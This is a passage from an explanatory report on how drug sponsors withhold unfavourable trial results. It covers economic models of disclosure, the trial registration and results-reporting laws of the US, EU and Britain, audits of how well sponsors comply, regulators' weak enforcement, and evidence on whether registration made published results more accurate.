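Doctors hear nothing about 70 drugs, 20 of which are good, so the probability that a drug is good when its sponsor is silent is 20/70, or about 29%. This helps a sponsor hiding a bad result, because the figure would be zero if doctors knew the truth. Sponsors that ran no trial are worse off, since doctors would put the figure at 50% if they knew there had been no trial. Those sponsors would like to prove that they have nothing to hide, but it is hard to prove that a document does not exist.

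A sponsor gains more by hiding a bad result when trials are less common. If sponsors tested only 10% of drugs, a drug whose sponsor stayed silent would still have a 47% chance of being good. If they tested 90%, the chance would be 9%, and if they tested every drug it would be zero, so unravelling would occur again.

These figures assume that doctors work out what a sponsor's silence implies. A doctor who ignores the silence still believes the drug has a 50% chance of being good, which is even better for the sponsor.

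### What registration adds, and what it leaves out

A compulsory register would show doctors which 60 drugs had been through a trial. If a sponsor said nothing about one of those drugs, doctors could infer that the result was bad, because they would know that only the other 40 had never been tested. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1999) found a similar effect in financial markets: the more likely investors are to learn that a firm has information, the worse the news must be before the firm withholds it.

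For this to work, the register needs completion dates, because a trial that is still running has no results either. Even then, registration may not be enough. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models a company whose trial can be positive, negative or inconclusive. The company can hide a result but cannot forge one, and its profits rise with doctors' opinion of the drug. In this model, a compulsory register alone does not end selective reporting.

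Suppose that one trial in five is inconclusive. The 60 trials then produce 24 positive results, 24 negative ones and 12 inconclusive ones. If sponsors publish only the positive results, doctors see 36 registered trials with no results, and six of those 36 drugs are good. Doctors would therefore give each of these drugs a 17% chance of being good, so a sponsor with a negative result still gains by staying silent. Registration shows only that a trial took place, but a public results database also lets sponsors show what it found. Sponsors with inconclusive trials will want to post their results, because doing so raises doctors' confidence in the drug from 17% to 50%. Only the negative trials are then left without results, so doctors can identify them.

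None of this helps unless someone checks the register. If one doctor in ten does so in the simpler example, where every trial is conclusive, doctors' average confidence in a bad drug with a hidden trial falls only from 29% to 26%. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, studied a monopolist some of whose customers do not know that its product might be harmful. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose. It is more likely to disclose if it can inform the customers who know about the possible harm without alerting the rest. Whatever its motive, Merck similarly told the FDA but not journal readers about VIGOR's three late heart attacks.

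Doctors don't all have to check for missing results, as long as someone with influence does. IQWiG did this when it refused to assess reboxetine without Pfizer's missing data. An insurer, a journal or a guideline committee could use a register in the same way.

Grossman thought disclosure laws were most useful when buyers had no idea what to ask. A register helps such buyers by naming particular trials they can ask about. He also warned that under a very broad duty to disclose, sellers who fear lawsuits may publish so much that buyers cannot find what matters. This is a reason to require a short table of results for the planned outcomes as well as a thousand-page study report.

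### Twenty trials of a useless drug

Hiding results does even more damage when a sponsor runs many trials, because some will succeed by luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it beats placebo. Out of 20 trials, one is expected to look positive, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Many drug trials use a test that counts differences in either direction, which halves the chance of a false success to 2.5%. A sponsor would then need about 40 trials to expect one.

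If the sponsor publishes only the positive trial, readers see a single successful trial. The published benefit will also look substantial, because a small trial can pass the significance test only if the difference happens to be large. With 150 patients split equally between drug and placebo, trials of a useless drug that passed by chance would show an average effect size of about 0.34. The average for real antidepressants in the FDA's files was 0.31. A doctor reading one such article could not distinguish the useless drug from a working one, even if the sponsor had reported that trial honestly.

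A reader who sees only one successful trial doesn't know how many trials the sponsor ran. Chance alone would produce about one success in 20, whereas the antidepressant trials in the FDA's files succeeded about half the time. A register that listed all 20 trials would alert a careful reader that the one success might be due to chance, even if the sponsor never posted the other 19 results.

### How disclosure rules can discourage trials

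A sponsor that must publish bad results may decide not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the standard version of this argument. In its basic model, each firm sells a different product and does not know how much harm its product causes. The firm can pay to find out and can prove what it learns. Consumers reason correctly but can't tell whether a silent firm has done any tests. The firm is not liable for the harm, and no regulator tells it what to test.

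The earlier example of 100 drugs shows how the argument works. Suppose a drug earns its sponsor $1 million for every percentage point of doctors' confidence that it is good:

| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | $28.6m | $50m |
| Trial shows the drug is good | $100m | $100m |
| Trial shows the drug is bad | $28.6m (hidden) | $0 |
| Average earnings with a trial | $64.3m | $50m |
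| What the trial is worth to the sponsor | $35.7m | $0 |

The sponsor would pay up to $35.7 million for a trial if disclosure were voluntary, but nothing if it were compulsory. This is partly because compulsory disclosure stops it from hiding a failure. It also makes running no trial more profitable, because doctors no longer suspect a sponsor that has run no trial of hiding a bad result.

Unlike the firm in the example, a firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model can adjust its price to what it learns. Testing is therefore worth something to the firm even under compulsory disclosure, though usually less than it is worth to society. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, testing is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, because firms test more and the public hears about more safe products.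 It can also leave society worse off, because people keep buying products the firm knows are harmful. They looked for a simple rule to separate the two cases but found none.

Dahm, González and Porteiro reached a similar result for drug trials. In their model, combining a compulsory register with a results database makes every trial and its outcome public, but it also leads companies to run fewer trials. The register deters some trials even without the database.

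Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, considered a company that can run a series of experiments without the public knowing how many. If doctors expect five experiments and the company reports four, they will assume that the fifth went badly. The company therefore has to run all five and report everything, even if it would have preferred to stop at three. The extra research costs the company money but can benefit the public, and a compulsory disclosure rule may remove the reason for doing it. Henry's argument is hard to apply to antidepressants, where companies did not report everything. He also identified cases in which the company withholds evidence, which make compulsory disclosure more attractive.

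### When the deterrent is weak or reversed

Mandatory disclosure can deter a sponsor from running a trial only if the sponsor is free to skip it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms test, it should also make them disclose what they find. No government has that much control, but a company cannot get a new drug approved without trials. Suppose a new drug has an even chance of a positive trial, and earns $100 million if the trial is positive and nothing otherwise. The trial is worth $50 million to the sponsor whether or not disclosure is mandatory, because a failed drug earns nothing even if the sponsor hides the result. The deterrent should be much stronger for optional trials of drugs already on sale, which are the main subject of *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*. Those trials matter a great deal to patients because they can reveal harms that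 the approval trials were too small or too short to detect.

Liability can also remove the effect. If a company had to compensate every injured customer in full, whether or not it had been careless, customers would not need to know the risk, and voluntary and compulsory disclosure would have the same result. The company would still want to learn the risk to set its price, and if customers could reduce the harm by taking precautions, it would even want to publish bad news. Drug companies face much less liability than this, and many Vioxx plaintiffs lost in court. Liability for carelessness alone does not remove the effect in the model, because firms take just enough care to avoid paying.

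Very sceptical doctors would reverse the effect. Dahm and colleagues show that if doctors can work out when a trial is worth running, the best policy is a voluntary results database with no compulsory register. If a company had good reason to run a trial but posted no results, doctors would assume the results were negative. In the example above, if doctors expected every sponsor to run a trial, a sponsor that posted nothing would earn nothing, and the trial would be worth $50 million instead of $35.7 million.

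This would be hard for doctors, who would need to know what each trial costs and what the company stands to gain. If doctors cannot do it, Dahm and colleagues see a choice between more trials with no rules and fuller information about fewer trials with a compulsory register and database. They cautiously favour the register and database, because the information gained is about drugs that are less well known. The assumption that doctors cannot do it seems more realistic, since journal readers saw a 94% success rate for antidepressants and few questioned it.

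Even when companies hide nothing, they can choose weak studies. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a seller who can study a product secretly and at no cost. In one example, buyers start 25% confident that the product is good, and the seller can obtain a certificate proving only that the chance is at least 50%. A rigorous study whose success would put the chance at 80% would succeed 31% of the time. A weaker study whose success would put it at just 50% would earn the same certificate half the time. Buyers cannot tell which study the seller ran, so they take the certificate to mean 50%. The seller therefore runs the weaker study and reveals whatever it finds. Real trials are expensive and their results do go missing, so the model fits medicine only loosely, but it gives a reason to register a trial's design as well as its existence.

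These models are theoretical, so we can't use them to estimate how many trials a disclosure law would deter. Turner's antidepressant figures give a rough idea of how many it would have to deter to do net harm. Of the 74 trials, journals reported only 40 in agreement with the FDA's verdict. If compulsory disclosure had made every report accurate, doctors would have had fewer accurate reports only if it had also deterred more than 34 trials, or 46%. This calculation crudely counts every trial as equally useful. But companies ran these trials to get their drugs approved, so it's very unlikely that disclosure would have deterred that many.

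The size of the deterrent also depends on how strictly the government enforces the rule. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that inspects companies and fines those it catches hiding results. In this model, stricter enforcement reduces both hiding and testing, so a government may do better to tolerate some hiding than to enforce the rule so strictly that trials stop altogether in some markets. Still, in most of the paper's examples, enforcement left society better off.

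They also found that inspections can make hiding results more tempting. If inspectors in the 100-drug example exposed half of the 30 hidden results, doctors would hear nothing about 55 drugs, of which 20 were good. Doctors would then raise their estimate of the chance that a silent sponsor's drug is good from 29% to 36%, which would benefit the sponsors that escaped detection.

The fine therefore has to be large. Suppose most sponsors obey the rule, so doctors take silence to mean that no trial took place, and a silent sponsor earns $50 million if it isn't caught. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, a $50 million fine is just enough to remove the expected profit from hiding a bad result. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be $450 million.

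## Registration and reporting laws, and how well they are obeyed

The economic models suggest that a register of trials works best alongside a public results database and fines large enough to make hiding results unprofitable. American law now provides for a register, a results database and fines, and European law is similar, but the fines are too small to deter the maker of a bestselling drug. Lawmakers and journal editors introduced these rules piecemeal over almost thirty years, starting with a register that was mainly a service for patients.

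### How the rules grew

The US Congress required a register of drug trials in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Sponsors testing drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases had to enter each trial's purpose, its locations and who could join. They did not have to report the results, and Congress set no specific penalty for leaving a trial out. The National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), opened the register in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov.

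Journal editors then made registration hard to avoid. In September 2004, soon after GSK had agreed to publish its own trial data, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The group included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If a trial began enrolling in July 2005 or later, the sponsor had to register it before the first patient joined. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months.

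The editors' rule got much of its force from its timing, because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result, when it still hopes to publish a success. A company that already has a bad result may not want to publish an article, so an editor's refusal is no threat.

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which went further than the editors by requiring results to be reported. The government published the detailed regulations, known as the final rule, only in 2016, and they took effect in January 2017.

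The EU set up a database of drug trials for regulators in 2004, but the public could not search it until 2011, according to DeVito (2022). In 2012 the European Commission told sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, although software delays pushed the final deadline to December 2016.

An EU regulation adopted in 2014 replaced this system, but it did not apply until 31 January 2022, when a new register called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS) opened. *Navigating the transition* describes the three-year changeover, which ended in January 2025.

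Britain had left the EU by then, and British sponsors had no legal duty to make results public. New British rules on registration and publication took effect on 28 April 2026. They also require sponsors of drug trials to offer participants a summary of the results within 12 months, according to *Approaches to sharing trial results with adult patients and the public*. Only about half of the British trials that finished in 2023 had shared their results with participants or were doing so.

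### One American trial, from registration to fine

The American law covers a trial of the diabetes pill if the trial assigns patients to treatments, tests a product that the FDA regulates and has a link to the United States, such as a hospital there. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug in people, which mainly look for a safe dose.

Suppose the first patient enrols on 1 March 2027, and the last patient has the six-month blood sugar test on 1 June 2029:

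| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Register the trial | 22 March 2027, 21 days after the first patient enrols |
| Post results, or certify a delay | 1 June 2030, one year after the last patient's test |
| Post results after certifying a delay on the last possible day | 1 June 2032 at the latest |

The 21-day grace period for registration makes the law slightly weaker than the journal editors' rule. The register entry describes the trial's design, the treatments, who may join, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The company must keep the entry up to date, and the register preserves old versions, so anyone can see whether the company later changed the primary outcome.

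The company must report results within one year of the last patient's test for the primary outcome, even if the trial goes on measuring other things. It must report how many patients took part, the results for each primary and secondary outcome, and any adverse events, and supply the protocol and statistical plan. The results have to be in the register itself, so a journal article does not satisfy the law.

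A company can postpone reporting its results if it is still seeking approval for a drug. If it certifies a delay before the original deadline, the deadline moves to 30 days after the FDA approves or refuses the drug, or two years after the certification, whichever comes first. The company can also request a waiver, or an extension for good cause. The delay lets a company keep its results from rivals during development, but the public may see no results until after the drug is on sale.

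Once the company submits its results, staff at the National Library of Medicine review them. They can spot a table with no units or an outcome reported for more patients than took part, but they do not check the figures against hospital records. Submissions often need several rounds of corrections. The United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on these reviews, according to *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results.

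If the company neither posts results nor certifies a delay by the end of June 2030, the FDA may send a pre-notice, a preliminary letter that gives the company 30 days to correct the problem. If the FDA then confirms the violation, it can issue and publish a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the company another 30 days. After that, the company risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, on top of up to $10,000 for the original violations. The statute sets these amounts, and the government raises them for inflation.

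At $10,000 a day, a company that kept withholding results for a year would owe about $3.65 million. That would hurt a small firm but not the maker of a bestselling drug. In the earlier example of a sponsor that earned $50 million by withholding results, an agency that caught one offender in ten needed a fine of $450 million to deter it, which would take 123 years to build up at the daily rate.

A company can also avoid the daily fine by waiting for the formal notice and then posting within 30 days. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs staff, quotes 2020 FDA guidance in which the agency "generally intends" to seek fines from companies that have not acted by then. A company that expects this has little financial reason to post on time.

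The exemptions also leave large gaps. Companies do not have to post the results of phase 1 trials, where a danger may first appear, so volunteers for a later trial of a similar drug may be unable to look them up. The law also does not cover trials that finished before it took effect, including all 74 antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied. Many patients still take those drugs.

### What Europe does differently

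The EU regulation covers drug trials run by universities as well as companies. Sponsors must post a scientific summary of the results and a summary for laypeople within 12 months of the end of a trial in adults, or within 6 months if the participants are children. A participant in a diabetes trial should be able to learn from the lay summary whether the pill lowered blood sugar and what side effects it had, without knowing statistics.

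American sponsors enter their results into fixed tables, whereas European sponsors upload a document. The older European register asked for structured results, so the new system is worse in this respect. Staff at the US National Library of Medicine review each submission, but staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) do not. The EMA plans to require a structured numerical format but has not announced a date.

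Responsibility is also more divided. The EMA runs the register and can see when a result is missing, but it has no power to fine anyone. Regulators in 30 countries supervise the trials and can punish sponsors.

Europe has been more open than the United States about study reports. Since 2016 the EMA has published the long clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug, after removing personal and confidential details. It suspended publication in 2018 as it prepared to leave London because of Brexit, and for several years published reports only for COVID-19 products. Citeline's *EMA To Restart Landmark Clinical Trial Transparency Policy In September* describes the plan for a gradual restart, which began in 2023.

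The Cochrane researchers spent about four years trying to get reports of this kind on Tamiflu from Roche. But the EMA receives them only when a company applies for approval. A trial run later, to promote a drug already on sale or to test it against a rival, may never produce a report that the EMA can publish.

### What the audits counted

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) is the main independent audit of the American law. Sponsors had submitted results within the one-year deadline for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials with results due (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time to submission was 424 days, about two months past the deadline.

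In March 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of trials that were "highly likely" to fall under the law and were past their deadline had no results in the register. That implies about 70% had results, slightly more than in the 2020 audit. But the FDA did not give the number of trials or list them in its announcement, so the increase could reflect a different choice of trials.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 7,274 trials on Europe's older register had results due. Sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of them, or 49.5%. Because the European rules had few exemptions, it was easier than in the United States to tell which trials they covered.

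Careless entries in the European register could also make the reporting rate look too high or too low. One trial was listed as having finished in 2041. More seriously, 29.4% of finished trials had no completion date, so the researchers could not tell whether the results were due and left these trials out. Of the 3,270 undated trials that otherwise qualified, 722 (22%) had results. If nine in ten of the undated trials were due, as among trials with dates, including them would lower the overall rate from 49.5% to about 42%. On the other hand, the register listed 5,754 trials as finished in some countries but not in others, and 63% of those had results, which is higher than the overall rate.

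The first audit of the new European register came out in 2026. Its lead author was Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, who summarised it in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Of 234 trials with results due, 116 had reported fully and on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had not fully reported. A letter from Health Action International (2026) and 19 other groups breaks down the 98:

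| What was wrong | Trials |
|---|---|
| No scientific results document | 47 |
| A document without the number of participants, the results for every primary outcome, or both | 47 |
| Full scientific results but no lay summary | 4 |

Some of the documents in the middle row stated that nobody had analysed the results yet. Others had blacked-out figures, and a few left it unclear whether anyone had joined the trial. Bruckner concluded that sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside the files.

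Bruckner was also campaigning for stricter enforcement, so he had an interest in a striking finding. But his team archived its data and code, and anyone can open the documents to check whether they contain results. The test was lenient, because the researchers looked for only two of the 24 items the law requires, according to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*. Some of the 136 trials that passed may therefore have broken the law in other ways. Citeline sells services that help companies comply with these rules, so it benefits when they worry about compliance, but here it was repeating a limitation the researchers had acknowledged.

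### Why the percentages are not comparable

The two European audits produced almost the same headline figure, 49.5% in 2018 and 49.6% (116 of 234) in 2026. It would be easy to conclude that the new law had changed nothing. But Goldacre and colleagues counted a trial as reported if the register contained a link to results, however late. Bruckner's team required usable results and a lay summary by the deadline. Changing the definition changes the 2026 rate considerably:

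| Audit | What counted as reporting | Trials due | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Results within one year | 4,209 | 40.9% |
| United States, 2020 | Results at any time | 4,209 | 63.8% |
| United States, FDA, 2026 | Results at any time | Not given | 70.4% |
| Older EU register, 2018 | A link to results at any time | 7,274 | 49.5% |
| New EU register, 2026 | Usable results and a lay summary, on time | 234 | 49.6% |
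| New EU register, 2026 | Usable results and a lay summary, at any time | 234 | 58.1% |
| New EU register, 2026 | Any scientific results document, at any time | 234 | 79.9% |

The last row most closely matches the 2018 method. By that measure, reporting rose from about half to four-fifths. But a quarter of the uploaded documents lacked basic data, so a doctor looking for results would not see the large improvement that an agency counting files would.

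The trials also differ. The American figures leave out phase 1 trials and those with a valid certificate of delay. The 2018 audit covered trials that had finished years earlier, so their sponsors had had more time to post results. The 234 trials in the 2026 audit had reached their deadlines within four years of the new register's opening, so short trials and trials that stopped early were probably overrepresented. They are also a small early sample from a register that now holds more than 8,400 trials of the same kind, and the rate could change a lot as larger trials finish.

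Outsiders may also not know about permitted delays, so a trial that looks overdue to them may be within the law. A team in Poland has built a public dashboard of results in the new EU register, and the dashboard shows a different compliance rate from the EMA's. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) suggests that deadline extensions might explain the difference.

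### Companies and universities

In most of these comparisons, companies reported a larger share of their trials than universities and hospitals did. In the older EU register, Goldacre and colleagues found results for 68.1% of the company trials whose results were due, compared with 11.0% for other sponsors. In France, 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a register within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre also found that American companies complied more often than universities.

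Non-commercial sponsors ran about a third of the due trials in the 2018 audit. The reporting rates for commercial and non-commercial sponsors imply that this third accounted for nearly three-fifths of the missing results, so a law covering only drug companies would not have applied to most of the unreported trials.

Experience and staff probably explain much of the difference. Sponsors with many trials reported 77.9% of them, while sponsors with the fewest reported 18.4%. A large company can employ people just to post results, whereas a hospital doctor may run one trial, then change jobs and leave nobody in charge of its registry entry.

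American universities report more of their trial results than the European figures might suggest. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. After five years, 46% had results in ClinicalTrials.gov, and 19% had no results anywhere, even as a conference abstract. Many of these trials fell outside the 2007 law. The paper cites a rate of 77% for trials that the American rules cover, as evidence that a legal duty raises reporting even without fines. The difference is consistent with that, but trials under the law are also more likely to have a company sponsor, which would raise the rate anyway.

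British universities got much better at reporting their trials after a parliamentary committee pressed them over missing results, although they were not fined. By May 2021, the most active British non-commercial sponsors had posted results in the EU register for 94% of the trials whose results were due, compared with 55% for leading non-commercial sponsors across Europe. This suggests that most universities can report their results if someone senior insists.

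None of this proves that companies have stopped hiding bad results. Suppose a company runs 100 trials, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail, and posts results for 90. If the ten missing trials are a random mixture, the success rate in the public record will still be about 50%. If all ten are failures, it will be 56%. An auditor would find 10% of results missing in both cases, and couldn't tell the cases apart without knowing what the missing trials found.

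Sarah Wicks and David Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA regulation, think sponsors rarely hide results deliberately. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), they blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible and sponsors that no longer exist. They advise the kind of sponsors that the FDA accuses, so their experience isn't neutral evidence. But the poor record of universities, which usually have no product to protect, supports their view. The FDA commissioner's charge that companies suppress bad results may also be true of some of the missing trials, though the audits can't show how many.

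### Letters instead of fines in the United States

On 24 February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that an exemption in the final rule contradicted the 2007 act. The exemption meant that sponsors did not have to post results for trials that ended before January 2017 if the FDA had not approved the product by the time the trial ended, even if it approved the product later. These trials mattered to doctors because they often included the ones the FDA relied on to approve the product. The journalist Charles Seife and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, had brought the case against the Department of Health and Human Services.

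The ruling in *Seife v. HHS* restored the duty to report results from about a decade of trials. Certara's *New FDA guidance on penalties relating to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that records that had complied with the rules could now become noncompliant. But the FDA still had to find the missing trials and pursue their sponsors to get the results posted.

The FDA has pursued very few apparent violations. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 19 a year, and eight formal notices, all since 2021. In March 2026 the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed quality review. At 19 a year, sending a pre-notice for each trial would take about 160 years.

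The process is also slow for the sponsors it does reach. Dates in the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* and its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices can be matched for seven sponsors. The pre-notice gave each of them 30 days, but the formal notice followed a median of 13 months later, with a range of about 9 to 25 months.

Novartis, Genzyme and Celgene have all received pre-notices, but none of the eight recipients of formal notices was a large drug company. Five were smaller companies, two were individual doctors and one was an Italian foundation. Large companies may have posted their results after receiving a pre-notice. UAEM, a student-founded group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that the formal notices had been highly successful at getting results posted.

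The FDA's list of formal notices still showed no fines in July 2026. UAEM had already observed, when there were only five notices, that the agency had never fined anyone under these rules. The NIH can also withhold grants from researchers who fail to report. That could matter more to a university than a fine, but it does not affect a company that pays for its own trials.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about the 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It asked them to comply voluntarily before it considered further action. If neglect is the main cause of the missing results, reminders could recover many of them. But a company that is hiding a failed trial already knows that the result is missing, so a reminder without a credible fine gives it little new reason to act.

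One case shows how hard it can be to tell neglect from concealment. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, sponsored a trial of its drug Diclegis for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents. In a pre-notice dated 17 March 2026, the FDA told the company that the results appeared to be missing from the register. Duchesnay had entered results into the library's system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the submission. A company trying to hide results would have had little reason to enter them, but the effect on doctors treating pregnant adolescents was the same as if it had hidden them.

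Duchesnay did not resolve the matter quickly enough for the FDA, which sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October 2026 (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). Duchesnay had already received a pre-notice, so its October letter was probably a formal notice, which would start the 30 days before daily fines become possible.

The letters may also cost companies money through lawsuits. *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that people suing over a drug could demand these letters and use them as evidence that the company concealed a risk. After Vioxx, large companies have good reason to take that warning seriously. The threat is much weaker when a drug never reached the market, because nobody outside its trials has taken it.

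### Reminders and missing checks in Europe

European regulators have been just as reluctant to punish sponsors. In 2022 six national regulators were prompting sponsors to report and could fine them up to €250,000 (Taylor, 2022, *Active effort to improve clinical trial data publication ‘remarkably successful’*). But sanctions would probably be complicated and slow to impose, so regulators might seldom use them, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*. By August 2026 no sponsor had been punished for failing to report in the new register (Citeline).

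Some regulators did not know which results were missing. One told TranspariMED in 2026 that it had no way to identify overdue trials. Spain's regulator was responsible for 52 of the 234 due trials, more than any other, and half of those 52 had not been fully reported on time. Eleven had no results, nine had documents that lacked key data, and six had reported late, according to TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results*.

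The EMA responded within three weeks of the 20 health groups' complaint in June 2026. Its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) announced that sponsors would get reminders by email as well as inside the register, and that national regulators could now track late results. The EMA also promised to publish figures on reporting every quarter.

The first figures suggest that reporting has improved. By the autumn, fewer than 10% of due trials were missing results, according to Bruckner. In the earlier audit, 20% had no scientific document. The EMA's reminders may explain much of this improvement, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different groups of trials and the agency can account for extensions that outsiders cannot see.

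The EMA's figure also does not show whether the documents contain usable results. Regulators do not appear to check the contents, so a sponsor that uploads an empty report could count as compliant. Sponsors that ignore reminders do not seem to receive a formal warning. The American review system costs money and delays some results, but it makes an empty report much harder to pass off as a real one.

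Pressure on universities may come sooner from their funders. Bruckner's organisation reports that a French ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials. The hospital group for greater Paris has promised that by 2028 it will post the results of all the trials it funds. As with the British universities, neither measure depends on a drug regulator being willing to take a sponsor to court.

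### The FDA's refusal letters

All these rules rely on sponsors to report their results. A regulator can also publish information it already holds. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the reasons. Until 2025 it generally kept these letters confidential, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

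Companies' announcements left out most of what the FDA wrote when it declined to approve their drugs. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. They could read the letters because they worked at the FDA. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release. The press releases covered only 93 of the 687 points in the letters, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients on the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

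In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters, mostly about drugs it later approved. In September it released another 89, including some about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Turner and colleagues were limited to approved drugs, a gap that these letters partly fill.

Refusal letters are not a substitute for posted results. The FDA blacks out confidential passages, and the letters list objections rather than the full results of each trial. If a company abandons a drug after a bad trial and never applies for approval, there is no letter to publish. The policy would not have revealed the deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, for example, because Merck never applied to sell Vioxx for that disease.

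If the FDA had immediately published its October 2002 letter to GSK about Paxil, doctors could have read the agency's conclusions on the three failed trials in children with depression eight months before it publicly advised against prescribing the drug to these patients.

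## Whether published results changed after registration

A sponsor can obey every registration and reporting rule without giving doctors a more accurate picture of its drug. It could post its results on time in a register that few doctors read, then publish an article that promotes a different outcome. Most compliance audits would miss this because they cover only the register. Researchers have tested whether the rules made the published evidence more accurate by comparing trials from before and after the reforms, and trials that sponsors registered on time with trials they did not.

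### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The largest change appears in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later.

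All 25 of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before their results were published, and none of the earlier 30 were. Registration could explain the drop if it stopped researchers from choosing a primary outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to make those the primary outcomes, the success rate of the later trials could have been as high as 56%, almost the same as the rate before 2000. This calculation shows how much choosing outcomes afterwards could raise the success rate, but not whether the earlier researchers did so.

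The timing makes registration a less convincing explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the register opened, so many had probably started before anyone could register them. Registering a trial late can still commit researchers to their outcome measures before they see the results, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether trials were registered before publication.

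Standard heart care also improved over these decades, which left less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this may explain some of the drop. They doubt that the later treatments were less promising, because researchers had already studied nearly all of them. But eight of the 25 later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, and none of the eight found a benefit. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running its trials. Tougher comparators don't explain the drop, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

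The earlier trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Ten of their 17 successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. This difference does not fully explain the fall in the success rate. Among trials whose primary outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a similar event, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

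Failure is common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 such trials. The 8% rate is still strikingly low, but it comes from only 25 trials, and so much changed at once that registration may have caused most of the drop or very little of it. The study also provides little evidence about companies that hide failed trials, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials whatever the result. Registration could at most have changed outcome switching here.

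### Checking articles against the FDA's verdicts

The FDA's files allow a better test. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged half of these trials successful, about the same share as in the trials of older drugs.

Two other studies used the 2007 law as the dividing line and covered drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration*, looked at drugs for heart disease and diabetes. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, looked at drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Companies had nearly always published their successes, so the useful figure is the share of unsuccessful trials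 that appeared in a journal with a conclusion matching the FDA's:

| Drugs | Earlier trials | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Heart disease and diabetes | 2 of 25 (8%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Neurological and psychiatric conditions | 12 of 29 (41%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

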